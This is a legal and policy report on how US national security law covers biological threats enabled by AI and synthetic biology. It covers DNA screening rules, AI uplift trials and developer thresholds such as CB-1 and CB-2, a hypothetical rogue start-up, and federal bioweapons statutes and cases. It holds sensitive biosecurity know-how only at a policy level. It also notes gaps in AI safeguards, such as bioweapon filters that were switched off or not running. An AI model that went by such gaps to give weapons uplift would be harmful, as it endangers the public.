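# How US National Security Lawyers Could Address Catastrophic Biological Threats Enabled by AI and Synthetic Biology

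## The threat, the lawyers and the kinds of law involved

Synthetic biology is the design and building of biological parts or organisms, including ones not found in nature. Much of the work starts from synthetic nucleic acids, which are DNA or RNA made to order by machine. A researcher sends a sequence to a supplier as a text file and receives the molecule by post, or prints it in the laboratory on a benchtop synthesizer. In *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, describes the technology as fundamental to US biotechnology but warns that people could misuse it and cause harm, deliberately or not. Scientists showed what such misuse might involve in 2002, when they chemically synthesized poliovirus. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams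 and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history of US safeguards with that experiment and describes most of the later safeguards as reactive.

Two kinds of AI model matter here. Text-based models such as chatbots, trained mainly on written language, can explain a concept, find a protocol or suggest why an experiment failed, so they may help a person who lacks training. Biological AI models, trained on biological data such as sequences or protein structures, predict how a molecule will behave, and some propose new designs, but their users generally need to know already what to ask for. The policy debate is about "uplift", the ability a tool adds to what a user could do without it, and experts dispute how large that uplift is.

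### The path from an idea to an agent

*Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the making of a pathogen or toxin into a planning phase and a physical phase. Planning includes forming the idea, gathering knowledge and, for some projects, designing changes to the organism. The physical phase includes obtaining materials, laboratory work and release. Real projects backtrack and repeat steps, but the boundary between the phases still matters a good deal to lawyers because a plan alone cannot infect anyone.

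Few laws apply at the start of this path. At the idea stage, the government can do little except make failure and capture look likely, so Batalis places disease surveillance and the tracing of agents to their makers here. Knowledge is also hard to control, because scientists publish their methods so that others can repeat them. Batalis points out that much of what a chatbot offers is already in journals, laboratory guides and online videos. Federal law largely lets AI developers decide which questions their chatbots will refuse.

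There is a clear legal line between designing a biological agent on a computer and planning to create it. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20 (the July 2026 research policy), bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous. It does not prohibit purely computational work, even the design of novel agents, unless a foreign country, institution or person "of concern" takes part. The policy applies once a funding proposal includes plans to create the designed agent. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that an interagency group will monitor work that combines AI and biology, which the White House chose over prohibiting computational work.

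More rules apply once a project needs money and materials. Federal grants carry safety conditions. Suppliers of synthetic DNA may screen orders by checking who the customer is and whether the order contains sequences of concern (stretches of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin). Export controls cover some shipments abroad. Ordinary laboratory equipment is harder to police because schools, community laboratories and hobbyists also buy much of it, often second-hand.

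The Federal Select Agent Program covers laboratory work with select agents, the pathogens and toxins on a federal list, regardless of who funds it. Anyone in the United States who possesses, uses or transfers a select agent must register. After a release, the government turns to criminal investigation, public health powers and emergency statutes, and to international law if a foreign state was responsible.

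Because the rules apply unevenly, a university scientist using a federal grant to study a listed pathogen faces several of them before the first experiment. Someone using private money to work on an unlisted organism may face very few until late in the process, when prevention is hardest.

### Lawyers outside their usual ground

National security lawyers work in or advise federal departments and agencies, the military and the White House. They handle intelligence, defense, law enforcement, export and emergency law. They routinely use laws including Title 10 of the US Code, which governs the armed forces; Title 50, which covers intelligence and national defense; and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most US sanctions. None of these laws was written to address DNA orders or laboratory registration.

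Other agencies hold most of the power over such things. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention runs the select agent program jointly with the Agriculture Department's animal and plant inspection service. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) sets terms for a large share of biomedical grants. Under a 1986 framework, the Food and Drug Administration, the Agriculture Department and the Environmental Protection Agency divide the oversight of biotechnology products. The Commerce Department licenses many sensitive exports, and NIST, which is part of Commerce, develops standards for screening. A Pentagon lawyer who knows the law of armed conflict thoroughly may not know whom to call about a suspicious order. Batalis describes US biodefense as fragmented and lists information-sharing among the resulting problems.

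Approaches developed for other weapons also transfer poorly to biology. Lala Qadir, a former official of the White House science office, compared biological and nuclear weapons in a national security law conference talk that Duke University published as *Lala Qadir on "Biosecurity"*. A nuclear program needs scarce material, specialized equipment and heavy infrastructure, which governments can monitor. A biological program needs much less, and an agent can spread across borders and mutate after release. Her contrast is somewhat too neat, since the physical phase still requires skill and equipment. But it explains why biological law cannot rest on controlling one scarce material, and why she asked legal scholars for new ideas.

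In *Two Terribles*, published in the summer 2025 issue of the Chicago Journal of International Law, James E. Baker, who directs Syracuse University's Institute for Security Policy and Law, argues that national security lawyers have paid too little attention to two dangers on the scale of nuclear weapons. One is the loss of US satellites to an attack, and the other is the use of AI and synthetic biology to create novel biological weapons. Baker (2025) calls the article a "warning order", the military term for a notice that tells units to prepare for a coming mission. He doubts that bans can manage the risk from AI and synthetic biology, because both have large peaceful uses. He wants lawyers across the government, not just specialists, to master existing law, find its gaps and propose ways to fill them before an emergency.

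Baker also calls the law on these threats "inchoate", which best describes the law on privately funded research, agents not on the select agent list, and AI-assisted design. Other parts are well established. Congress outlawed biological weapons decades ago, and the select agent rules are detailed and enforceable. Since he wrote, the White House has issued stricter policies on research and DNA screening, but both still depend on federal funding for enforcement, so the gaps he described largely remain.

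### Six kinds of legal instrument

An official needs constitutional or statutory authority to act, and the form of a rule determines how far that authority reaches. Six forms recur in this field.

| Instrument | What it is | Whom it binds | How it ends or changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | An act of Congress | Everyone it covers, with or without federal money | Congress must pass another act, or a court must strike it down |
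| Regulation | A rule an agency issues under a statute | Everyone the statute lets the agency reach | The agency must usually give public notice and take comments; Congress or a court can also undo it |
| Executive order | A President's directive to the executive branch | Federal agencies; private parties only where other law gives the President that power | Any President can revoke it with a signature |
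| Funding condition | A term attached to federal money | People and institutions that take the money | The executive branch can usually revise it; a recipient can avoid it by declining the money |
| Voluntary commitment | A promise or code that a company or profession adopts | Nobody, in most cases, as a matter of law | Those who made it can drop it |
| Treaty | An agreement between states | States; private persons usually only through a domestic statute | States can amend it or withdraw under its terms |

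Recent history shows how much the last column matters. In December 2024 Batalis listed the main federal mechanisms for overseeing biological research. Three have since ended. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI, in January 2025. The July 2026 research policy replaced the 2024 policy on high-risk research, and the 2024 framework for screening DNA orders lasted until November 2026. The select agent regulations, which rest on statute, outlasted all three, and the July 2026 research policy expressly leaves them in force.

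A single rule often passes through several of these forms. Executive Order 14292, which President Trump signed in May 2025, called for a new policy on dangerous research. The White House then produced the July 2026 research policy, and NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced it to grant recipients on July 28. The rule reaches scientists as a term in their awards. A lawyer has to trace it to the award to learn whether it binds a particular laboratory, and back to the policy and the executive order to learn how long it will last.

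Funding conditions can carry heavy penalties. The National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, issued on November 5, 2026 (the 2026 screening policy), requires recipients of federal life sciences money to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security organization, explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that a violation can cost an institution its funding and up to five years of eligibility. A violation can also bring liability under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. A private laboratory that takes no federal money faces none of these penalties. The White House acknowledges the same limit for research in a footnote to the July 2026 research policy, which says that stopping all DGOF research by US entities requires further statutory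 action.

Screening in the DNA synthesis industry began with voluntary commitments. Epstein and colleagues date the first screening software to the mid-2000s, when private groups built it for gene synthesis companies to use if they wished. A company that screens pays for software and staff and loses some customers to competitors that don't. A statute would put the same cost on every supplier in the US market, which neither a voluntary commitment nor a funding condition can do. That helps explain why the industry supports writing screening requirements into law. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, counts this support among the sources of the issue's political momentum.

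The main treaty is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972, which bans developing, producing, acquiring and keeping biological weapons. A party may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. The convention binds the United States as a state, so prosecutors need the criminal statute that Congress passed to carry it out before they can charge a person.

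### Rules that list agents and rules that look at what agents do

Any rule on biology has to identify what it covers. A list-based rule names the things it covers. The select agent regulations, for example, require a pathogen's holder to register only if the pathogen is on the list. A function-based rule describes an effect and covers anything that produces it, including agents no one has named before.

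A laboratory manager can check a list of agents in minutes, and a defendant cannot easily plead ignorance of it. The strongest reason to look at function is that a list does not cover agents nobody has catalogued, and biological AI models could make such agents easier to design.

Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that federal oversight has shifted its focus from a limited list of regulated pathogens to the potential consequences of the research. The July 2026 research policy lists seven outcomes, including greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment and the re-creation of an extinct agent. Research counts as DGOF if it seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of causing one of these outcomes and could also have significant negative consequences for society.

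That breadth means that applying the policy requires judgment. For research that merely has the potential for such an outcome, the test is whether scientists with relevant expertise would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", and two competent reviewers could easily disagree about that. Screeners of DNA orders face a harder version of this problem because they see a sequence but not a research plan. Batalis notes that the risk of a sequence depends on its use and that the functions of many sequences are unknown. Software that predicts function may help, but somebody must still decide how harmful a predicted effect must be, and how certain the prediction, before a supplier holds an order.

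The health department's preparedness office (ASPR) had already recommended the wider test to suppliers. Its guidance, described in *synthetic nucleic acid screening*, treats any sequence that contributes to disease or toxicity as a sequence of concern, whether or not it comes from a regulated agent. In *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, Ram (2026) wrote on October 2 that the 2024 framework would begin judging sequences by function instead of resemblance on October 13, but that the government had not issued the guidance it had promised to make the change workable. The White House replaced the framework just over three weeks after October 13.

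Criminal law defines biological agents broadly but limits the offense by purpose. The federal definition, which the July 2026 research policy borrows from the criminal code, covers any microorganism or infectious material capable of causing death, disease or other harm to a living thing. Read alone, it would cover the pathogens in any hospital laboratory. But prosecutors must also show that the defendant meant the agent for use as a weapon, or held it in a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. A supplier with only a sequence file and a delivery date has much less evidence of purpose. The 2026 screening policy therefore uses both a list of sequences of concern and an algorithm for identifying them, and makes NIST responsible for both, according to NTI.

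## Judging how much AI adds to the biological threat

A lawyer drafting a regulation, a warrant application or a request to Congress about AI-assisted biology has to say how much difference the AI makes. Claims about this difference, called uplift, are easy to misread because they often omit part of the comparison. A usable claim specifies the user, the task and the help that user would have had without the AI. The lawyer also needs to know who measured the uplift, since AI developers produce much of the evidence about their own products.

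### What written tests measure

Much of the concern that AI adds to the biological threat comes from the very high scores of text-based AI models on written biology tests. One of these tests is the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Virologists wrote its 279 questions about laboratory methods and failed experiments, leaving out explicitly hazardous material.

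Experts find the test hard. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports expert accuracy of 21.1% on the 107 questions that need no image. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated June 9, reports an expert average of 22.1% on a version with images, on which Mythos 5 scored 56%.

A lawyer can fairly conclude that a leading model answers practical virology questions better than the experts who took the test, but not that an untrained person could use the model to make a virus. The test involves no physical work, and the people who wrote the questions already knew what to ask.

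### The 2025 laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested novices directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked, while the other 77 also had the leading chatbots of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous answers switched off.

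Both groups worked without guidance for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Their tasks involved a harmless virus and together modeled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether a participant finished three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks. It did best in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

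So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The 1.42 should be quoted with that interval, because the data fit anything from a moderate hindrance to a gain of a little over two and a half times. The estimated probability of some benefit is 85.5%. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

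The participants' chat records help explain why good test scores led to so little practical benefit. The chatbots gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for cloning they often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong reagents. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to spot such errors or to ask the right follow-up question. Heavier chatbot users did no better at cell culture than lighter users. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense if much of the skill is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

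The trial cannot show what 2026 models add. GPT-5, one of its newest models, reached participants on August 7, 2025, about two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk" and point to newer biology-specific tools that make fewer errors in sequence analysis. The trial also doesn't show whether a novice could set up a laboratory or obtain the materials, because the researchers supplied both and split the work into separate tasks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, though funders had no authority over the design.

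### The developers' own thresholds

AI developers publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities and add safeguards when a model reaches one. In July 2025 ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks for users, became the first product that OpenAI classed as "High" for biological risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025). A model is High if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT agent system card* that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and had classed it as High as a precaution. It gave the same reason for classing GPT-5 as High in that model's system card a few weeks later.

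Anthropic had taken a similar step with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, explaining that it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic science backgrounds. Press coverage easily turns that into a claim that the model can provide such uplift. A lawyer should cite the 2025 designations as evidence of how two companies chose to act under uncertainty. The laboratory trial partially tests those designations because it included Claude Opus 4 and, near the end, GPT-5. It found no large benefit to novices, but it was too small to show that the precautions were unnecessary.

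Anthropic's 2026 findings are more worrying, mainly for people who already have training. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

- CB-1 covers known weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage.
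- CB-2 covers novel weapons. A model reaches it if it can stand in for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier, so that a well-resourced team would no longer need to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.

Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, though it finds it hard to be fully confident whether a model passes that threshold. It judges that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2, but calls this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It also believes that, without safeguards, the model can significantly help well-resourced attackers. The public version, Fable 5, is the same model with filters that block much biological work. Anthropic considers the catastrophic risk from novel weapons low, but higher than for any of its earlier models.

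The strongest single piece of evidence came from a benign exercise on a crop disease. Six pairs, each with a PhD biologist and an expert in using AI, had 16 hours with Mythos 5 to plan a defense against a hypothetical engineered plant pathogen. The biologist was a plant disease specialist in three pairs and a general microbiologist in the other three. Two of the three generalist pairs outperformed all the specialist pairs. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. The result is striking, but the exercise was very small and had no control group, since every pair used the model. The pairs also produced only plans on paper.

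Mythos 5 did less well in other tests. Reviewers rarely saw an idea they considered new, and the model sometimes continued with a plan after detecting flaws in it. Five three-person teams who worked on catastrophic scenarios said the model helped them least with acquisition and production, and every plan they wrote had critical gaps. Anthropic could not test in a laboratory whether any of the model's biological designs would work.

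Later models have not changed the classification. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as CB-1 but not CB-2. In September it released the successors Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as a single model with two levels of safeguards. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of the public evidence, agreed that the model probably falls short of CB-2. But it objected that Anthropic's finding relied on the subjective judgments of perhaps fewer than ten experts, and that no third party had verified it.

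All of these designations are self-reported. Outsiders take part in some of the testing. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry lists external biology tests by SecureBio, and specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte tested Mythos 5. But Anthropic still ran most of its evaluations in-house, and each developer decides for itself whether a model has crossed its threshold. Lawyers are used to weighing statements from interested parties. Anthropic's admission that its product could help a capable attacker carries more weight than a reassurance would because it invites regulation, although a developer may also benefit from making its model look powerful.

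### Whether knowledge is still the main barrier

People who expect AI to make dangerous biology more accessible argue that a lack of know-how has stopped most people from attempting it, and that chatbots now supply that know-how on demand. The crop exercise supports their argument, as does an unexpected result in the laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices without AI managed it. If skills like that are easier to learn than experts assumed, better instructions could help a novice accomplish more than past experience suggests. Users are also getting better at questioning chatbots, and the models keep improving.

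Skeptics reply that written instructions were never the main obstacle. Laboratory work requires manual skill and judgment that specialists find hard to explain, as well as materials, equipment, money and time. More than nine in ten participants in the trial failed to finish the core tasks, even though they had eight weeks in a stocked laboratory and no need to hide what they were doing. Anthropic's teams likewise got the least help with the physical work.

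The unresolved disagreement is about why people fail even with good instructions. If they make mistakes that a better model could diagnose from a photograph or a data file, each new release will lower the barrier further. But if they lack practice and supplies, better chatbots will help little until automated laboratories or contractors do the physical work. The skeptics have stronger measured evidence on untrained individuals, but it is based on models more than a year old. The 2026 evidence suggests that AI substantially helps trained scientists with planning and design outside their specialty, though most of that evidence comes from one developer.

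A lawyer writing a careful memo in December 2026 would therefore assess the two groups separately. The lawyer would not cite the trial as proof that AI adds nothing to the biological threat, or a CB-1 designation as proof that a student can build a weapon.

### The test case

A hypothetical case shows the law's weak points most clearly. A start-up in the United States employs a few trained biologists. It is funded entirely by private investors and has never taken federal money. Its staff use an AI model to design an altered virus that could be more harmful to people than the original and is on no government list of dangerous agents. The company orders the DNA from a supplier that serves only private customers. It plans to build the virus in its own laboratory, and nobody has fallen ill so far.

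In the harmful version, the founder intends to release the virus and hides that purpose behind a plausible business plan. In the reckless version, the founders want to develop a medical product. One of their scientists warns them in writing that the altered virus might spread more easily than the original. They understand the warning but go ahead without an outside safety review because their investors expect results. These founders are reckless in the usual criminal law sense because they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

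The two versions look almost identical from outside. The AI developer sees a series of technical questions, and the DNA supplier sees a sequence and a company name. Anthropic reported meeting this problem in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports five case studies of biological research with both peaceful and harmful uses. According to Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Anthropic could not determine whether the research was legitimate and shut the work down.

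Those cases are self-reported too, and they show that scientists bring sensitive work to chatbots, but not that the chatbots gave them uplift. They also show that a company can act on much less evidence than a prosecutor. Anthropic can close an account because it is unsure about a customer, but uncertainty about the start-up's purpose may leave a prosecutor with no case.

### Applying the 2018 risk framework

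In 2018 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government on science, published *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* at the Defense Department's request. The report proposes four factors for deciding which uses of synthetic biology deserve the most concern. The factors help rank capabilities against each other but do not give a probability of attack.

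| Factor | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Usability of the technology | How easy and costly the technology is to use, how fast it is developing, what barriers remain and how it combines with other technologies |
| Usability as a weapon | Production and delivery, the possible scale of casualties and how predictable the results are |
| Requirements of actors | The expertise, resources and size of organization that a project needs |
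| Potential for mitigation | The ability to deter or prevent an attack, recognize it, trace its source and manage the consequences |

AI has probably had its largest effect on the usability of the technology. In 2018 the committee was less concerned about people altering existing viruses than about people re-creating known ones, partly because scientists had a limited understanding of how to engineer complex viral traits. AI models that predict function from sequence could improve that understanding. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 unpublished RNA data from the company Dyno Therapeutics and asked it to predict how the sequences would perform. The model scored above the 90th percentile of the 57 skilled people who had attempted the same task. Anthropic calls such a result a "necessary but insufficient" early indicator of the ability to design new biological sequences, and a whole virus is far more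 complicated than a single strand of RNA. The start-up's design step in the test case is still more plausible than it would have been in 2018, though nobody can say by how much.

The two versions of the case differ in whether the virus has to work as a weapon. A founder who means harm must still produce the virus, spread it and hope that it behaves as designed, and an alteration designed on a computer may well weaken it. Anthropic's testers found that Mythos 5 underestimated how biological complications add up. The reckless founders could cause an outbreak without any of this going right, because one infected laboratory worker could start it. The committee built its framework around deliberate misuse, so a lawyer who applied it mechanically would underrate the danger from the reckless start-up.

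Unlike the novices in the trial, the start-up has trained staff, investors' money and an ordinary business reason to buy equipment. The trial is therefore weak evidence about this company, and the crop exercise is a closer comparison. If AI lets general biologists do without a specialist, the company can also stay smaller, so fewer people could notice something wrong and report it.

Mitigation is the factor that law can change most directly, and the test case is designed to make it difficult. The AI developer's filters might stop the design work, but their coverage has had gaps. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, when roughly 50,000 people had access. The DNA supplier might question the order, but a list-based check could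 miss this virus, and the federal funding condition on buying DNA does not apply to this customer.

If the virus escaped, doctors might take time to recognize an illness they had never seen. Investigators tracing it would want the chat logs and order records, but could get them only if someone had kept them and the law let the government obtain them. They would also need the scientist's written warning to tell whether the accident was unforeseen or reckless, because it is the clearest evidence that the founders knew the risk.

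## Applying the criminal law and the rules on listed pathogens

The scientist's written warning matters because most federal crimes involving biological agents depend on what the defendant intended or knew. The rest depend mainly on whether the agent is on a government list. Congress wrote the central offenses in 1990 to carry out the BWC and added others after the September 2001 attacks. They are in *Title 18* of the U.S. Code, the main body of federal criminal law.

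| Section | Conduct | State of mind | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175(a) | Developing, making, acquiring, transferring or possessing a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon; helping a foreign state or organization to do so; attempts, threats and conspiracies | Knowledge, and a purpose that is not peaceful | Life |
| 175(b) | Possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies | Knowing possession; no weapons purpose needed | 10 years |
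| 175b(a) | Shipping, receiving or possessing a select agent as a "restricted person", such as a felon or fugitive | Knowledge | 10 years |
| 175b(b) | Transferring a select agent to someone who is not registered | Knowledge, or reasonable cause to believe, that the recipient is not registered | 5 years |
| 175b(c) | Possessing a select agent without the required registration | Knowledge | 5 years |
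| 175c | Making, engineering, synthesizing, acquiring, possessing or using smallpox virus without the health secretary's authority | Knowledge | Life, with a minimum of 25 years |
| 2332a | Using a weapon of mass destruction, including any weapon that involves a biological agent; threats, attempts and conspiracies to use one | Not stated, though using a weapon implies a deliberate act | Life, or death if someone dies |
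| 842(p) | Teaching how to make or use a weapon of mass destruction, or distributing information about it | Intent that the information further a federal crime of violence, or knowledge that the recipient intends this | 20 years |

Section 175(a) is the natural charge for a deliberate weapon. Its phrase "for use as a weapon" includes making or holding an agent for anything other than protective work, genuine research or another peaceful purpose, so prosecutors don't have to prove that the defendant chose a target or built a device to spread the agent. A threat is also enough for a charge, and some suspects reveal their purpose by making one. In 2018 the Department of Justice charged a Utah man it accused of mailing threats to senior officials and castor bean material to the President.

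Section 175(b) fits cases where investigators find a dangerous culture but no plan to use it. Section 2332a does not cover possession alone and matters mainly for its penalty, which can be death if the weapon kills someone.

Congress singled out smallpox because it found that no private person has a legitimate reason to hold the virus without government permission. The U.S. Code's ban on unauthorized possession covers any derivative of the main smallpox virus that contains more than 85% of the smallpox gene sequence. This threshold gives a jury a definite test, but it measures genetic similarity rather than danger, and nobody can set such a figure for a virus that does not yet exist.

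According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), section 842(p) makes it a crime to explain how to make or use a weapon only if the speaker intends a federal crime of violence or knows that the listener does. Since 2018, the Supreme Court has narrowed the phrase "crime of violence" in other statutes. In a shorter version of the study, the Congressional Research Service notes that prosecutors could probably also charge people who give such instructions with conspiracy or aiding and abetting.

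### Agents that people design or synthesize

The definitions in a 1990 law already cover organisms designed with AI. Section 178 of the U.S. Code defines a biological agent broadly and includes any "naturally occurring, bioengineered or synthesized component" of a microorganism or infectious substance. An altered virus still counts as a virus, whether a person or an AI designed it. The definition of a toxin likewise includes synthesized molecules. Congress added engineered products and components in 1996 and synthesized components in 2002, and sections 2332a and 842(p) use the same definition.

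The definition of a biological agent requires a physical thing that can do harm, so a sequence file, which cannot infect anyone, does not qualify. DNA fragments are a harder case. A component counts only if it can cause harm, and a fragment that does nothing until someone joins it to others may not. Prosecutors can charge attempt or conspiracy at this early stage, but only if they can prove what the person meant to do.

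### How the select agent program works

Two statutes from 2002 support the program. Under 42 U.S.C. 262a, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lists and regulates agents that threaten people. Under 7 U.S.C. 8401, the Agriculture Department does the same for agents that threaten animals or plants. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) run the program and share responsibility for "overlap" agents, which threaten both people and animals.

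In deciding whether to list an agent, HHS considers, among other things, how severely it affects people, how easily it spreads and whether treatments or vaccines exist. CDC (2026) counts 63 agents and toxins on the current list, which the agencies must review at least every two years. The latest completed revision took effect on January 16, 2025. It removed five agents, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024). APHIS (2024) identifies them as three species of Brucella bacteria, African horse sickness virus and a plant pathogen.

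That revision took effect about a year after it was proposed. The agencies had proposed it together with new biosafety and security requirements, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *What's New* (2024). HHS left the other changes to a separate rule, as CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024) explains. HHS can act faster when it knows what to list. In November 2021, for example, it added laboratory-made hybrids of the original SARS virus and the virus that causes COVID-19 through an interim rule that took effect immediately.

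The next step is registration with CDC or APHIS. The application covers the agents, the rooms and the people who will have access, and it names a responsible official who answers for compliance. The Federal Select Agent Program counted 230 registered entities in 2024, including universities, government laboratories and companies, 84% of them registered with CDC.

The FBI searches government databases to check whether anyone who will have access to listed pathogens falls into a restricted category. These categories include people with felony convictions or indictments, fugitives, unlawful drug users and members of terrorist organizations. The FBI does not judge whether the planned experiment is wise, and a founder with a clean record and a secret plan could pass.

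Registered laboratories must meet security and safety requirements, keep inventories and admit inspectors. They need approval before transferring an agent or carrying out restricted experiments, such as deliberately making a listed pathogen resistant to a useful drug. They must report any theft, loss or release. The statute allows civil fines of up to $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organization, before adjustment for inflation.

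The rules also cover some genetic material. A laboratory must register if it holds nucleic acids that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, even if it has not made the virus. It must also register if it holds synthetic nucleic acids that encode the active form of a listed toxin and that a cell or laboratory system can use to make the toxin. Listed agents remain covered if they are genetically modified, although the Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins List* allows exclusions for weakened strains and inactive toxins.

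An investigator in the test case should therefore ask early which virus the start-up altered. If the original was on the list, the altered version probably remains subject to registration, in which case knowingly possessing it without registering is a felony. The test case assumes that neither version is listed. The status of an extensively redesigned virus can also be unclear, because the regulations set no percentage, like the one for smallpox, at which a modified virus becomes a different one.

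### How a wrong section number defeated a ricin charge

*United States v. Gibbs* shows how literally a court may read a criminal statute that depends on a list. The House Judiciary Committee's *Effective Prosecution of Possession of Biological Toxins and Agents Act of 2019* (2019) recounts the facts. On February 2, 2017, a hospital in Fannin County, Georgia, called the sheriff's office about William Christopher Gibbs, who had reportedly tried to make ricin, a poison found in castor beans, and gotten it on himself. Officers found a bottle in his car whose contents tested positive for ricin. Prosecutors charged him under section 175b(c) with possessing a select agent without registration.

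Ricin was on the HHS list, but the criminal statute did not cite the section that listed it. In 2004 Congress tied section 175b to agents listed in sections 73.4 and 73.5 of the health regulations. Three months later HHS rearranged those regulations and put the agents that threaten only people, including ricin, in section 73.3. Congress did not correct the reference for 14 years, and prosecutors continued to charge the offense. The Department of Justice's *Little Rock Man Indicted After Producing Deadly Toxin Ricin* (2018) announced a charge under section 175b(c) and section 73.3, which the statute did not mention.

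Judge Richard Story dismissed the charge against Gibbs on September 21, 2018. The emptywheel blog post *In Dismissing Ricin Charge Against White Supremacist, Judge Throws Enforcement of Bioterrorism* (2018) quotes his order. Story reasoned that because the statute used the word "means" to define "select agent," he could not add anything Congress had left out, and that correcting the result was up to Congress. He noted that section 175(a) still prohibited possessing ricin for use as a weapon. Gibbs had been in jail for 20 months by the time of the dismissal, according to the Associated Press' *Judge rules North Georgia man's ricin possession didn't break law* (2018).

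The emptywheel post criticized the ruling because its logic removed every agent on the HHS-only list, even smallpox, from the possession offense. That reading of section 175b is correct, but prosecutors could still have charged possession of smallpox under section 175c. The more serious loss was the possession charge for other human pathogens found without evidence that they were intended for use as weapons.

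The U.S. Congress fixed the statute on July 25, 2019. Section 175b now refers to agents listed anywhere in part 73 of the regulations, so renumbering a section no longer changes what the crime covers. When HHS adds an agent to its list, the felony covers that agent too, but it does not cover a virus that HHS has not listed. A judge would not read ricin into the earlier version even though Congress had plainly meant to cover it, so a prosecutor has little hope of persuading a court to read in an unlisted virus.

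### What *Bond* means for broad readings

The Supreme Court gave prosecutors another reason for caution in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, spread irritant chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. The statute's definition of a chemical weapon, read literally, covered what she had done.

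The Court overturned the conviction. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, held that Congress had not clearly shown that it meant a weapons statute to reach a purely local crime that states already punish. The other three justices agreed with the result, but they thought the statute did cover Bond's conduct and in doing so exceeded Congress's constitutional power.

The biological weapons statute has a similar design. It implements a treaty, and its definition covers agents that harm people, animals, plants or food. Section 175(a), read literally, could apply to someone who deliberately gives a roommate a stomach bug. After *Bond*, a court would probably leave that case to state law.

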